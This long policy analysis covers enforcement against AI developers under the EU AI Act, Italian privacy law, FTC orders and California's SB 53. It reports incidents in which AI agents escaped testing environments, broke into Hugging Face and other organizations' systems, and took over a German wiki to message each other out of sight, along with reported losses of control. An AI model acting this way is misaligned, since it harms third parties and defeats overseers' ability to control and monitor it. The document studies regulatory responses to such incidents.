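The European Commission's *Article 101* limits fines to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent is about 11 days of turnover, and the €15 million limit applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates a maximum fine of more than €9 billion for Alphabet. He gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for developers that withhold information, but Article 101 allows up to 3 percent for that too.

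To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, along with any commitments the developer made under the code of practice.

The earlier example, in which four developers each gain $20 million a month from a breach, gives some idea of how much such fines could deter firms. Suppose each developer has an annual turnover of $20 billion, so that the maximum fine is $600 million, and each is equally likely to be pursued.

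| Developers the Commission pursues | Breaking the rule pays if the cases last longer than |
|---|---|
| One of four | 7.5 months |
| Two of four | 15 months |
| All four | 30 months |

On the same assumptions as before, pursuing two of them would deter the group only if the Commission finished within 15 months.

The cap also weakens the incentive to end a breach quickly. A longer breach can justify a larger fine, but once the fine reaches 3 percent, further delay does not increase it. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but, unlike the Digital Markets Act, sets no rate for them.

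Losing access to the European market could be a stronger threat than a fine. A developer that earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose revenue equal to the maximum fine if it had to withdraw all its models there for 55 days. Withdrawing a single model would cost less, especially if customers could switch to an older model from the same developer.

Developers can challenge any of these decisions in the EU's Court of Justice. The court can review every Commission decision made under the act, according to the passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. Such cases normally start in the General Court. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a developer that appeals risks a larger one.

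A developer could challenge a demand for access to its model, or an order to withdraw it, in court long before facing any fine. It might have a good argument for suspending a withdrawal order during the appeal, because the model could be out of date by the time the court ruled. The court would have to weigh the developer's loss against the danger to the public.

### The August requests

Before the powers took effect, Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, reported that the AI Office was expected to start with problems common to all developers, such as safety and security. The office's first requests for information roughly matched this expectation.

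Accounts of the date differ. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. Mätzler is a lawyer at a firm that represents developers before the regulator, so he was in a good position to know. His date also fits with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on August 26 that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Mondaq gives August 29, which can't be right because it is later than Euractiv's report.

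One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these companies stopped people, or AI itself, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of their models after release.

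The other set of requests concerned copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions about copyright. The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

The copyright requests are close to industry-wide enforcement, at least against companies that seemed to be breaking the rule. Anyone can check whether a company has published a summary, so the AI Office could identify the likely offenders without expert evaluators. The next step will be harder because the Office will have to judge whether each summary is detailed enough.

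The safety requests were more selective. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send them to every developer because it had been in close contact with some for months. Skipping those developers rewards early cooperation and saves the AI Office work. But she didn't name the recipients, so a company that received a request could not easily tell whether the Commission was treating its competitors equally. Universal-Rundle's complaint began with a similar suspicion of unequal treatment.

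According to Euractiv, a company that failed to answer would get a second request before it risked a fine. A company could therefore use this stage to gain some time, as some did in antitrust cases.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

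Both companies told the Commission before the public, according to officials cited by Euronext. The officials said at the time that they might follow up more formally. The companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and summarized in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026)).

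OpenAI also reported a separate incident in which its agents had taken over an abandoned German wiki and used it to message each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that this happened in the spring, while the act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. A Commission spokesman confirmed the report in September but refused to say when OpenAI had sent it. If the report was months late, the Commission may have a simpler case over the delay than over the incident.

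On October 9 the Commission held a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to discuss models that had escaped human control. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had covered security, including whether models ran in environments they could not break out of.

Bloomberg reports that the Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the incidents and asked whether they had affected organizations in the EU. By late November, the Commission was also asking how many incidents there had been and how each company had since changed its risk assessments and security. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission wanted information on reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. It isn't clear whether the Commission asked these further questions in October or later. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur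 OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* says the Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on November 24, but no other report confirms this.

On December 4, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources in reporting that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month but perhaps not until January. The Commission had not announced any proceedings. Its spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

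Borak's August report mentions hacking incidents involving models from Meta as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. The public reports do not establish whether Meta or Google received the same questions about specific incidents. In August, Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. Bloomberg's report on the planned proceedings names only OpenAI and Anthropic.

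The Commission is pursuing two direct competitors together, so neither should lose business to the other by containing its agents more securely, though both could lose customers to a third developer. More secure testing environments might delay a release by days or months, and no public data show which is more likely.

The choice of targets could also affect how much other developers disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their incidents themselves, though Hugging Face had detected OpenAI's attack independently. If the Commission fines the two companies while a developer with similar incidents stays silent and goes unnoticed, others may conclude that disclosing incidents leads to fines. The Commission could counter this by reducing fines for companies that report promptly, as the SEC did for some firms over unrecorded messages, and by penalizing those that fail to report. It also needs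 other ways to learn of incidents, such as the secure channel the AI Office has set up for whistleblowers.

### Does the act cover testing before release?

The proposed cases face the same legal obstacle whether they target one developer or many. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack on Hugging Face therefore probably falls outside the act's reporting rules. Constantin also cites lawyers who think the exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach.

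The act's definitions support this reading. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company could argue that an unreleased model isn't yet legally a general-purpose AI model, and that the company's duties begin only when it releases the model.

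Others think the act applies. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, points out that one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to secure it and report serious incidents. The exemption covers work before release, so it seems unlikely to cover a model that customers were already using. OpenAI could reply that the test was research, even though it also sold the model. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, notes that two OpenAI models powered the agent, so the exemption might cover one but not the other. The Alliance's argument would also apply to Anthropic if any of the models in its incidents was already on the European market.

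Another argument concerns the developer's failures before the test. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. KultureGeek cites Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. If a developer's duties began only on release, the reference to development would have little purpose. But the companies could answer that Article 55 applies only to models the act already covers, so the argument is strongest for new versions of a model already on sale.

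The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents affected real organizations, but the developers had meant to test them in isolation, and a court might decide that an accident does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one.

The companies may also argue that the Commission cannot penalize them for the incidents because they happened before August 2. The companies already had duties under the act, but the Commission could not yet fine them for breaches. It would have a stronger case if it could show that their risk assessments remained inadequate after that date. The Commission has time to investigate, since it can impose a fine up to five years after a breach ends, and each step in the investigation restarts the five-year period (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

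This dispute gives the Commission a good reason to start with one or two cases, because a court ruling against OpenAI or Anthropic would clarify the exemption for every developer that tests models before release. The Commission could ask other developers to accept the outcome in advance, as five companies did in the FTC's case against Mohawk, or to adopt the same safeguards until the courts decide.

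If the companies win, the Commission will have to ask lawmakers to change the act, and developers could meanwhile test unreleased models without these duties. Other laws might still apply when an AI agent breaks into someone's computer.

### How long the cases could take

The closest precedent is the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which governs illegal content and other risks on online platforms. The Act's duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023. That December, the Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X over content moderation, transparency and deceptive design. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have done so four or five months after its AI Act powers began, only slightly longer than it took with X.

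The Commission sent X preliminary findings in July 2024 but did not fine it until December 2025, two years after opening the case. The €120 million fine covered X's paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission had still not decided the parts of the case about illegal content and manipulation. Those parts were closer to the questions it now faces about AI, because they concerned how well a company had assessed and reduced a risk.

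At the same speed, the Commission would reach its first decisions on OpenAI and Anthropic around the end of 2028. The first Digital Markets Act cases took 13 and 28 months, and a similar range here would put a decision between early 2028 and spring 2029. A developer that releases a major model every four months would release six more in two years. The Commission might therefore be deciding whether a company had adequately contained a model that the company no longer used.

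The AI Act's rules may give a company as little as 21 days to reply in writing to preliminary findings. But Article 101 sets no deadline for the final decision, and most of the time in X's case passed after the preliminary findings.

In January 2026, a month after fining X, the Commission opened another investigation into it under the same law, this time over Grok, an AI tool on the platform. Manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material had appeared there (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). The new investigation is only weak evidence that the first case failed to deter X, because the fine concerned different conduct and came only weeks earlier. It does show that the Commission can use a law other than the AI Act when an AI product causes harm on a large platform, though that option would be of little use against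 an agent that escapes from a laboratory.

Christoph believes the early cases also influenced other companies. He says platforms that might have treated the Digital Services Act as a formality changed their approach when they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. If he is right, the cases began to deter other companies well before the first fine. He gives no figures, and some platforms were responding to their own cases, since the Commission was also opening cases against TikTok, Meta and AliExpress.

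He also mentions that the officials who enforced the Digital Services Act could draw on years of experience with competition cases and had more staff than the AI Office. The first AI cases may be slower for those reasons alone.

### Calls for speed and American objections

Shortly before the powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups wrote to the Commission asking it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit that was among the organizations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few developers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. She suggested cyber risks as a possible starting point, but warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because nothing visible had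 gone wrong yet.

Touzet's argument for concentration depends on enforcement capacity. She estimated that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Two contested cases could take up much of the AI Office's capacity, and other developers might notice that it had less left for other cases.

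The Commission official described a gentler approach, a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Dialogue can produce changes sooner than a formal case, and the AI Office probably learned a good deal from it before August. But it works best when companies expect formal action if they don't cooperate. The AI Office used its formal powers after OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents did not satisfy it. The companies then had a stronger reason to answer fully, because incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request can lead to a fine.

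By November, campaigners wanted the Commission to go further. In an open letter described by Uuk, three organizations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked it to follow its requests, if necessary, with every further step the act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also worried that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission's first requests have the same weakness, since they rely mostly on developers' descriptions of their own practices.

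The United States is pressing in the other direction. In July, after the Commission announced Google's fines under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg expects the AI cases to increase these tensions because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

Both companies in the planned cases are American, but there is little evidence so far that the Commission chose them for that reason. They had disclosed serious incidents, and the August requests had also gone to companies in Europe and Asia. The evidence of bias would be stronger if the Commission learned of a similar incident at a European developer and did nothing.

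American pressure could still influence the timing, as it may have done in Google's case, though it may have eased a little since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's midterm elections. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU hopes a weakened Trump will make a global agreement on AI easier to reach. The Commission can keep asking questions without opening a case, which is likely to cause less conflict with Washington but does not require any developer to change how it tests its models.

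## Action against single AI companies in Italy and the United States

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT more than three years before the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers. American regulators have since acted against several AI companies, often one or two at a time. The table shows how long each action took and whether the companies changed their conduct.

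| Action | Concern | How long it took | Did the target change? | Did rivals change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ban on ChatGPT, 2023 | Privacy | 10 days from data breach to ban | Yes, within a month | Unclear |
| Italy's fine on OpenAI, 2024 | Privacy | 19 months from ban to fine, which a court annulled 16 months later | No evidence of further changes | No evidence |
| FTC order against Rytr, 2024 | Fake reviews | The FTC withdrew it about 15 months after announcing the case | It had to drop one service | No evidence |
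| FTC questions to seven chatbot companies, 2025 | Children's safety | All seven orders went out together | At least two did, under other pressure as well | Main rivals were also targets |
| FTC probe of AI companies, 2026 | Safety incidents and claims | Began in the summer, formal demands in October | Not separable from the effect of the incidents | No evidence |
| California's suit against OpenAI, 2026 | Safety of testing | Four months from the attack to the suit | It had tightened safeguards before the suit | No evidence |
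| Allegations under California's SB 53, 2026 | Catastrophic risk | No announced penalty | OpenAI denies any breach | No evidence |

The cases about privacy and fake reviews are only indirect evidence about rules meant to prevent catastrophes.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. On April 11 the Garante suspended the ban and listed the changes it wanted, according to Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judgment in OpenAI's later challenge.

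ChatGPT returned on April 28. By then OpenAI had published a fuller explanation of how it used personal data for training, given Europeans a form to object to that use, and started asking Italian users to confirm their age. Because the form was also available outside Italy, a temporary order from one national regulator changed the product for much of Europe within a month.

The ban worked quickly because OpenAI could not serve Italian users until it had dealt with the Garante's demands, whereas Meta kept showing personalized ads during its case. Even so, OpenAI did not comply fully. The Garante had also told it to run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15, and later found that it had not done so.

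### A slow fine, then an annulment

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT came back. It formally accused OpenAI in January 2024, decided on a €15 million fine that November, and announced it in December. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had not reported the March 2023 breach to the Garante, and had no system for checking users' ages.

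OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period (Dataconomy, 2024), which would put that revenue at around €750,000. But the company also benefited worldwide from models trained on Italians' data.

In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later it annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had authority over the case. Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority for OpenAI, as it was for Meta, on February 15, 2024, when it recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's main European establishment. The Garante had opened formal proceedings only 20 days earlier.

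The Garante had sent Ireland its files on continuing violations but kept the ones it considered complete. The judge held that it should have sent the entire case, as regulators elsewhere had accepted when they handed over theirs. As the law firm ADVANT Nctm explains, the court upheld the first of OpenAI's ten objections and did not consider the other nine, so it never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law.

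PPC Land, a marketing news site, treats the ruling as a sign that companies can game European privacy enforcement. The dates give that view limited support, because OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, six days before the ban, and can't have been responding to it. But the effect was much the same as if OpenAI had moved to escape the fine, and another company could do so deliberately.

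The fast procedure fared better than the slow one. The judge noted that national authorities can still take urgent temporary measures, as Norway did against Meta, even when another country's regulator leads. These measures last at most three months, so a regulator must get the changes it wants in that time or persuade other authorities to continue.

### What other chatbots faced in Italy

While ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy, the Garante left a close substitute on the market, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model. A longer ban might have moved many users to Bing without improving anyone's privacy.

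The Garante has acted against other AI companies too. Eight weeks before it banned ChatGPT, it imposed a similar ban on Replika, a companion chatbot, although the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) calls the ChatGPT ban unprecedented. It fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025. Given that fine, PPC Land is right to call OpenAI's penalty the only GDPR fine on a generative AI launch only if "launch" excludes Replika, which was several years old. The Garante also blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, within days of its sudden rise in popularity.

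Google kept its Bard chatbot out of the EU until July 2023, almost four months after Bard's first release. This delay is the best candidate for an example of general deterrence, since Google might have learned from OpenAI's experience in Italy. But Google was also answering questions from the Irish regulator about Bard itself, so the delay may have had nothing to do with Italy.

### An FTC order that lasted about a year

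In September 2024 the FTC announced cases against five companies in a sweep it called "Operation AI Comply". The law firm Reed Smith notes that three of the cases concerned deceptive business opportunities. Although the FTC announced the cases together, they were not industry-wide enforcement, because the companies did not all follow the same practice.

One of the five, Rytr, sold an AI writing assistant. The FTC said customers could use it to produce detailed product reviews that were not based on experience. Rytr settled and accepted an order that banned it from offering a review-writing service. Developers of general chatbots, which could write the same reviews, were under no such order.

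On December 22, 2025, the FTC set the order aside. According to Inside Privacy, this was the agency's first step to carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan, which told it to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. The FTC also concluded that the facts it had alleged did not amount to a violation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports the FTC's view that the law does not let it condemn a product just because someone might misuse it.

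The FTC withdrew the Rytr order after its leadership changed. Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the case as a commissioner in 2024, was chairman by then. Those who agree with him will see the withdrawal as the correction of a mistake, much like the annulment of Intel's fine. Whether or not the order was a mistake, a company that accepts an FTC order can later escape it without winning in court. Ripple had more difficulty because a judge had issued the injunction against it and refused to lift it at the parties' request.

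The FTC's general rule against fake reviews, which took effect in October 2024, stayed in force. It applies to businesses that write, buy or sell such reviews, whichever tool they use.

### Questions to several companies at once

The FTC can also question several companies without accusing any of them of a breach, as it did with special reports in the garment industry. In January 2024, as part of a competition inquiry, it gave Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI 45 days to provide information about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers.

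In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission sent similar orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about companion chatbots, especially their effects on children. Within about ten weeks, OpenAI had introduced parental controls and Character Technologies had stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

The FTC's orders are the only action in the table after which several competitors are known to have tightened their rules at around the same time. The orders may have contributed little to these changes, because parents had already sued both companies over their children's deaths, and OpenAI had announced its parental controls before the FTC issued the orders.

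The FTC's current investigation covers more subjects. On September 30, 2026, the agency confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer over risks to consumers (CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Two weeks later it sent formal demands to Anthropic and OpenAI only. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and the agency also planned to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

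Further demands were to follow, but reports differ on who would receive them. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions other AI companies, while CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says only "third-party organizations", which could mean customers or victims. By mid-October, the FTC's investigation of the industry had produced formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, the same two companies the European Commission was questioning. The FTC had not accused either company of a breach.

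The FTC's legal powers could also lead it to treat similar developers differently. A deception case depends on what a company has told the public, so a developer that promised careful testing may be easier to sue than one that tested just as badly and promised nothing. The FTC can also challenge unfair practices without proving a false promise, but it must then show substantial harm to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid. The victims of the summer's incidents were mostly organizations whose systems the agents had entered, and many were not the developers' customers.

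### California sues OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, about four months after the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first state lawsuit over such cyberattacks. Bonta had opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. No judge has ruled on the claims.

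The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models in an insecure environment, knowing they were dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

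OpenAI's reply resembles Universal-Rundle's. A spokesman said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI has better evidence for this claim than Universal-Rundle had, because Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its own models. Bonta could answer that OpenAI's incident was unusually serious and that OpenAI withheld information. His office has also said it is monitoring the rest of the industry (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

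Four nonprofit organizations instead seek an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), was prepared days before the state's and relies on the same law. If they won, all five companies would be bound, so none could gain customers by being exempt while its rivals were restricted. But private plaintiffs under this law, unlike the attorney general, have to show that they lost money or property, so the case may fail before a court considers the safety of any model.

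OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards soon after the attack and published a framework for disclosing incidents on September 16, two months before Bonta filed California's suit. The suit therefore can't explain the changes the company has made so far. Other developers had also disclosed incidents by then, though Reuters notes that they often did so weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outside researchers had found the problem. It is too early to tell whether the suit will lead them to disclose sooner.

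California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. The court might instead count each misled customer as a violation, which could produce a far larger total. The state has also asked for an injunction and for any profits from the alleged misconduct, and either would probably matter more to OpenAI than a $400,000 penalty.

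Several other states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Fortune (2026) reports that Florida filed the first such state suit in June 2026, and eight states sued in October. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) had meanwhile sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states about the Hugging Face attack. Fifty state attorneys general could investigate many developers at once, but nothing requires them to divide the work, and the best-known company is an obvious choice for each of them.

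### Who enforces SB 53

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report before deploying each new frontier model and, every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

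A $1 million penalty is small for these companies. A large developer under the act has annual revenue above $500 million, so even the smallest takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. By comparison, the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to about 11 days of turnover for developers of general-purpose AI models. Repeated violations could raise the total in California, but a developer would have to expect a great many before the penalties exceeded the cost of delaying a profitable model.

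The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made the first public allegation within six weeks of the act taking effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's answer that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model could not, but admitted that it had no definitive test for this and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

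The dispute shows a weakness of letting each developer write its own rules. A developer can benefit from an ambiguous sentence in its own framework, and a ruling on that sentence would do little to clarify a competitor's framework. A court might still settle the general question of whether ambiguities should be read in the developer's favor.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times. Since May, OpenAI had promised in its framework to rate each new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control. The group said that OpenAI had published no such ratings for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it complied (*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). It cited its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach,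 but the Midas Project says that document contains no assessment for loss of control.

Anyone can check whether a rating is missing, so proving this allegation requires much less technical evidence than proving the first. Bonta has still announced no penalty under SB 53 for either. In February, his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Limited expertise may partly explain the lack of penalties. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, describes plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for this work. No public evidence shows that OpenAI's competitors changed their reports because of the allegations.

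The November lawsuit makes two claims, one under the unfair competition law and one under the law of public nuisance. The unfair competition claim can draw on breaches of other statutes, but SB 53 is hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack. Its definition of a critical incident covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model against its own developer. It does not clearly cover an agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone.

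OpenAI wants to close part of this gap. In August it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to bypass other organizations' security (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI was already adding such safeguards, so the amendment would mostly impose new costs on rivals that were not, which is what firm A wanted in the two-firm example. OpenAI may also think the rule is good.

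### Duties that recur every year

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, much as SB 53 does. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring every large developer to have an independent audit each year from 2028.

The audit does not depend on a complaint, an accident or a prosecutor's choice of target. A regulator that handles one case at a time, with each case taking four years, would need 20 years to examine all five developers in the earlier example. With a yearly audit, auditors examine all five every year, and the developers spend money and staff time on the audits at about the same rate. No developer gains an advantage from being examined later than the others.

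A missing audit report is as easy to detect as a missing summary of training data, so the regulator could pursue every late developer at once.

Other breaches will be harder to deal with. If a developer gets an audit but ignores the problems found, the state would need to bring an ordinary case against it, with evidence and appeals. The quality of the audits depends on who chooses and pays the auditors, as the Gujarat experiment showed. There may also be too few qualified people to examine every large developer properly, so the capacity shortage could move from the regulator to the auditors.

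Annual audits are also infrequent for a developer that releases a model every four months, since two of every three models could be on sale before the next audit began. Under SB 53, developers report on each new model, which suits that pace better, but they write the reports themselves. A state could combine the two approaches by having auditors check a sample of these reports, including some on models the developer uses only internally.

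State laws are harder to withdraw than the order against Rytr because an agency cannot repeal a statute, but a change of policy can still threaten them. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* notes that President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order cannot repeal these laws either, but Congress could override them, which would end the duties for every developer at once.

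## Ways AI developers can avoid or outlast a case

A case against an AI developer usually starts from a particular model or incident, and the developer can keep releasing models during the case. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of language model capability. GPT-4 led that index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

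### Models change faster than cases end

If the lead changed every seven weeks, it would change about 15 times during a two-year case, which is how long the European Commission took to fine X. It would change about 37 times during a five-year case, a plausible length for a decision followed by an appeal. These numbers are probably somewhat high, because Epoch AI counts even a tiny improvement as a change of leader. If a typical lead lasted ten weeks, there would still be 10 changes in two years and 26 in five.

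A change of leader often means that a different company has moved ahead, so it is weak evidence of how fast any one developer replaces its own models. But OpenAI has released models at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI's data, it released six numbered versions from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, about seven weeks apart on average. Some of these may have been modest updates.

Suppose the Commission opens a case on the day a model comes out and two years later orders the developer to withdraw it. By then most customers will have moved to newer models, so the developer loses little. The developer can also argue that findings about the old model's safeguards do not apply to its newer models. Other companies will also offer the same capabilities. Epoch AI has found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best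 closed models by an average of four months. At that rate, an equally capable model would have been available to download for about 20 months before the order.

An order stays relevant longer if it covers the company's practices, such as how the company contains any model it tests. The engine makers' decrees worked like this when they covered engines from any plant a company had owned. A fine doesn't become obsolete, and a ruling on what the law requires may be useful for years.

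Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that supervision after the event stops managing risk effectively once AI systems act by themselves, because the companies using these systems can neither foresee nor fully control what they do. Faster cases would not solve this problem. The paper proposes extending regulation to the developers and other suppliers who shape a system before it reaches its user. A case against one company is poorly suited to such a supply chain, since each company may know about only some of the risks.

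The safety frameworks that SB 53 makes developers follow also change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February 24 and July 8. A regulator alleging a breach would first have to establish which version applied when it happened. Some of the changes made the policy stricter. In April, for example, Anthropic (2026) gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. A revision does not excuse an earlier breach, but it can make an order to follow the old wording pointless.

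### Choices that affect which rules apply

A developer can also make choices that put a model, or the whole company, outside a rule. The choices below count as evasion only if the developer lies about them, for instance by understating how much computing power it used.

| Choice | Classification | Documented instance |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model just below a computing threshold | Avoidance if deliberate | No deliberate case known |
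| Keeping revenue below a threshold by dividing the company | Avoidance | None known |
| Using a model inside the company before release | Ordinary choice, or avoidance if the aim is to escape duties | Yes, but not with that aim |
| Withholding a product from one territory | Ordinary choice or avoidance, depending on the reason | Google's Bard in 2023, for unclear reasons |
| Declining the EU code of practice | Ordinary choice | Meta |
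| Signing only the code's safety chapter | Ordinary choice | xAI |

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Because SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies, a large developer could not get below the revenue threshold by moving its models into a small subsidiary.

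The computing thresholds are easier to stay under. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train V4 Pro, which it released in April 2026. That is 3 percent below the European threshold, but the estimate is too rough to show whether the model is actually below it. Nor is the estimate evidence that DeepSeek was trying to avoid the threshold, since a company with limited access to advanced chips has other reasons to use less computing power.

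DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored almost exactly the same on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5 had eight months earlier, with perhaps a seventh of the computing power. Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's computing power speculative, but if training keeps getting more efficient, dangerous models will eventually fall below a fixed threshold without any developer trying to avoid it. GPT-5 may have used too little computing power to reach California's threshold. The Commission can classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough.

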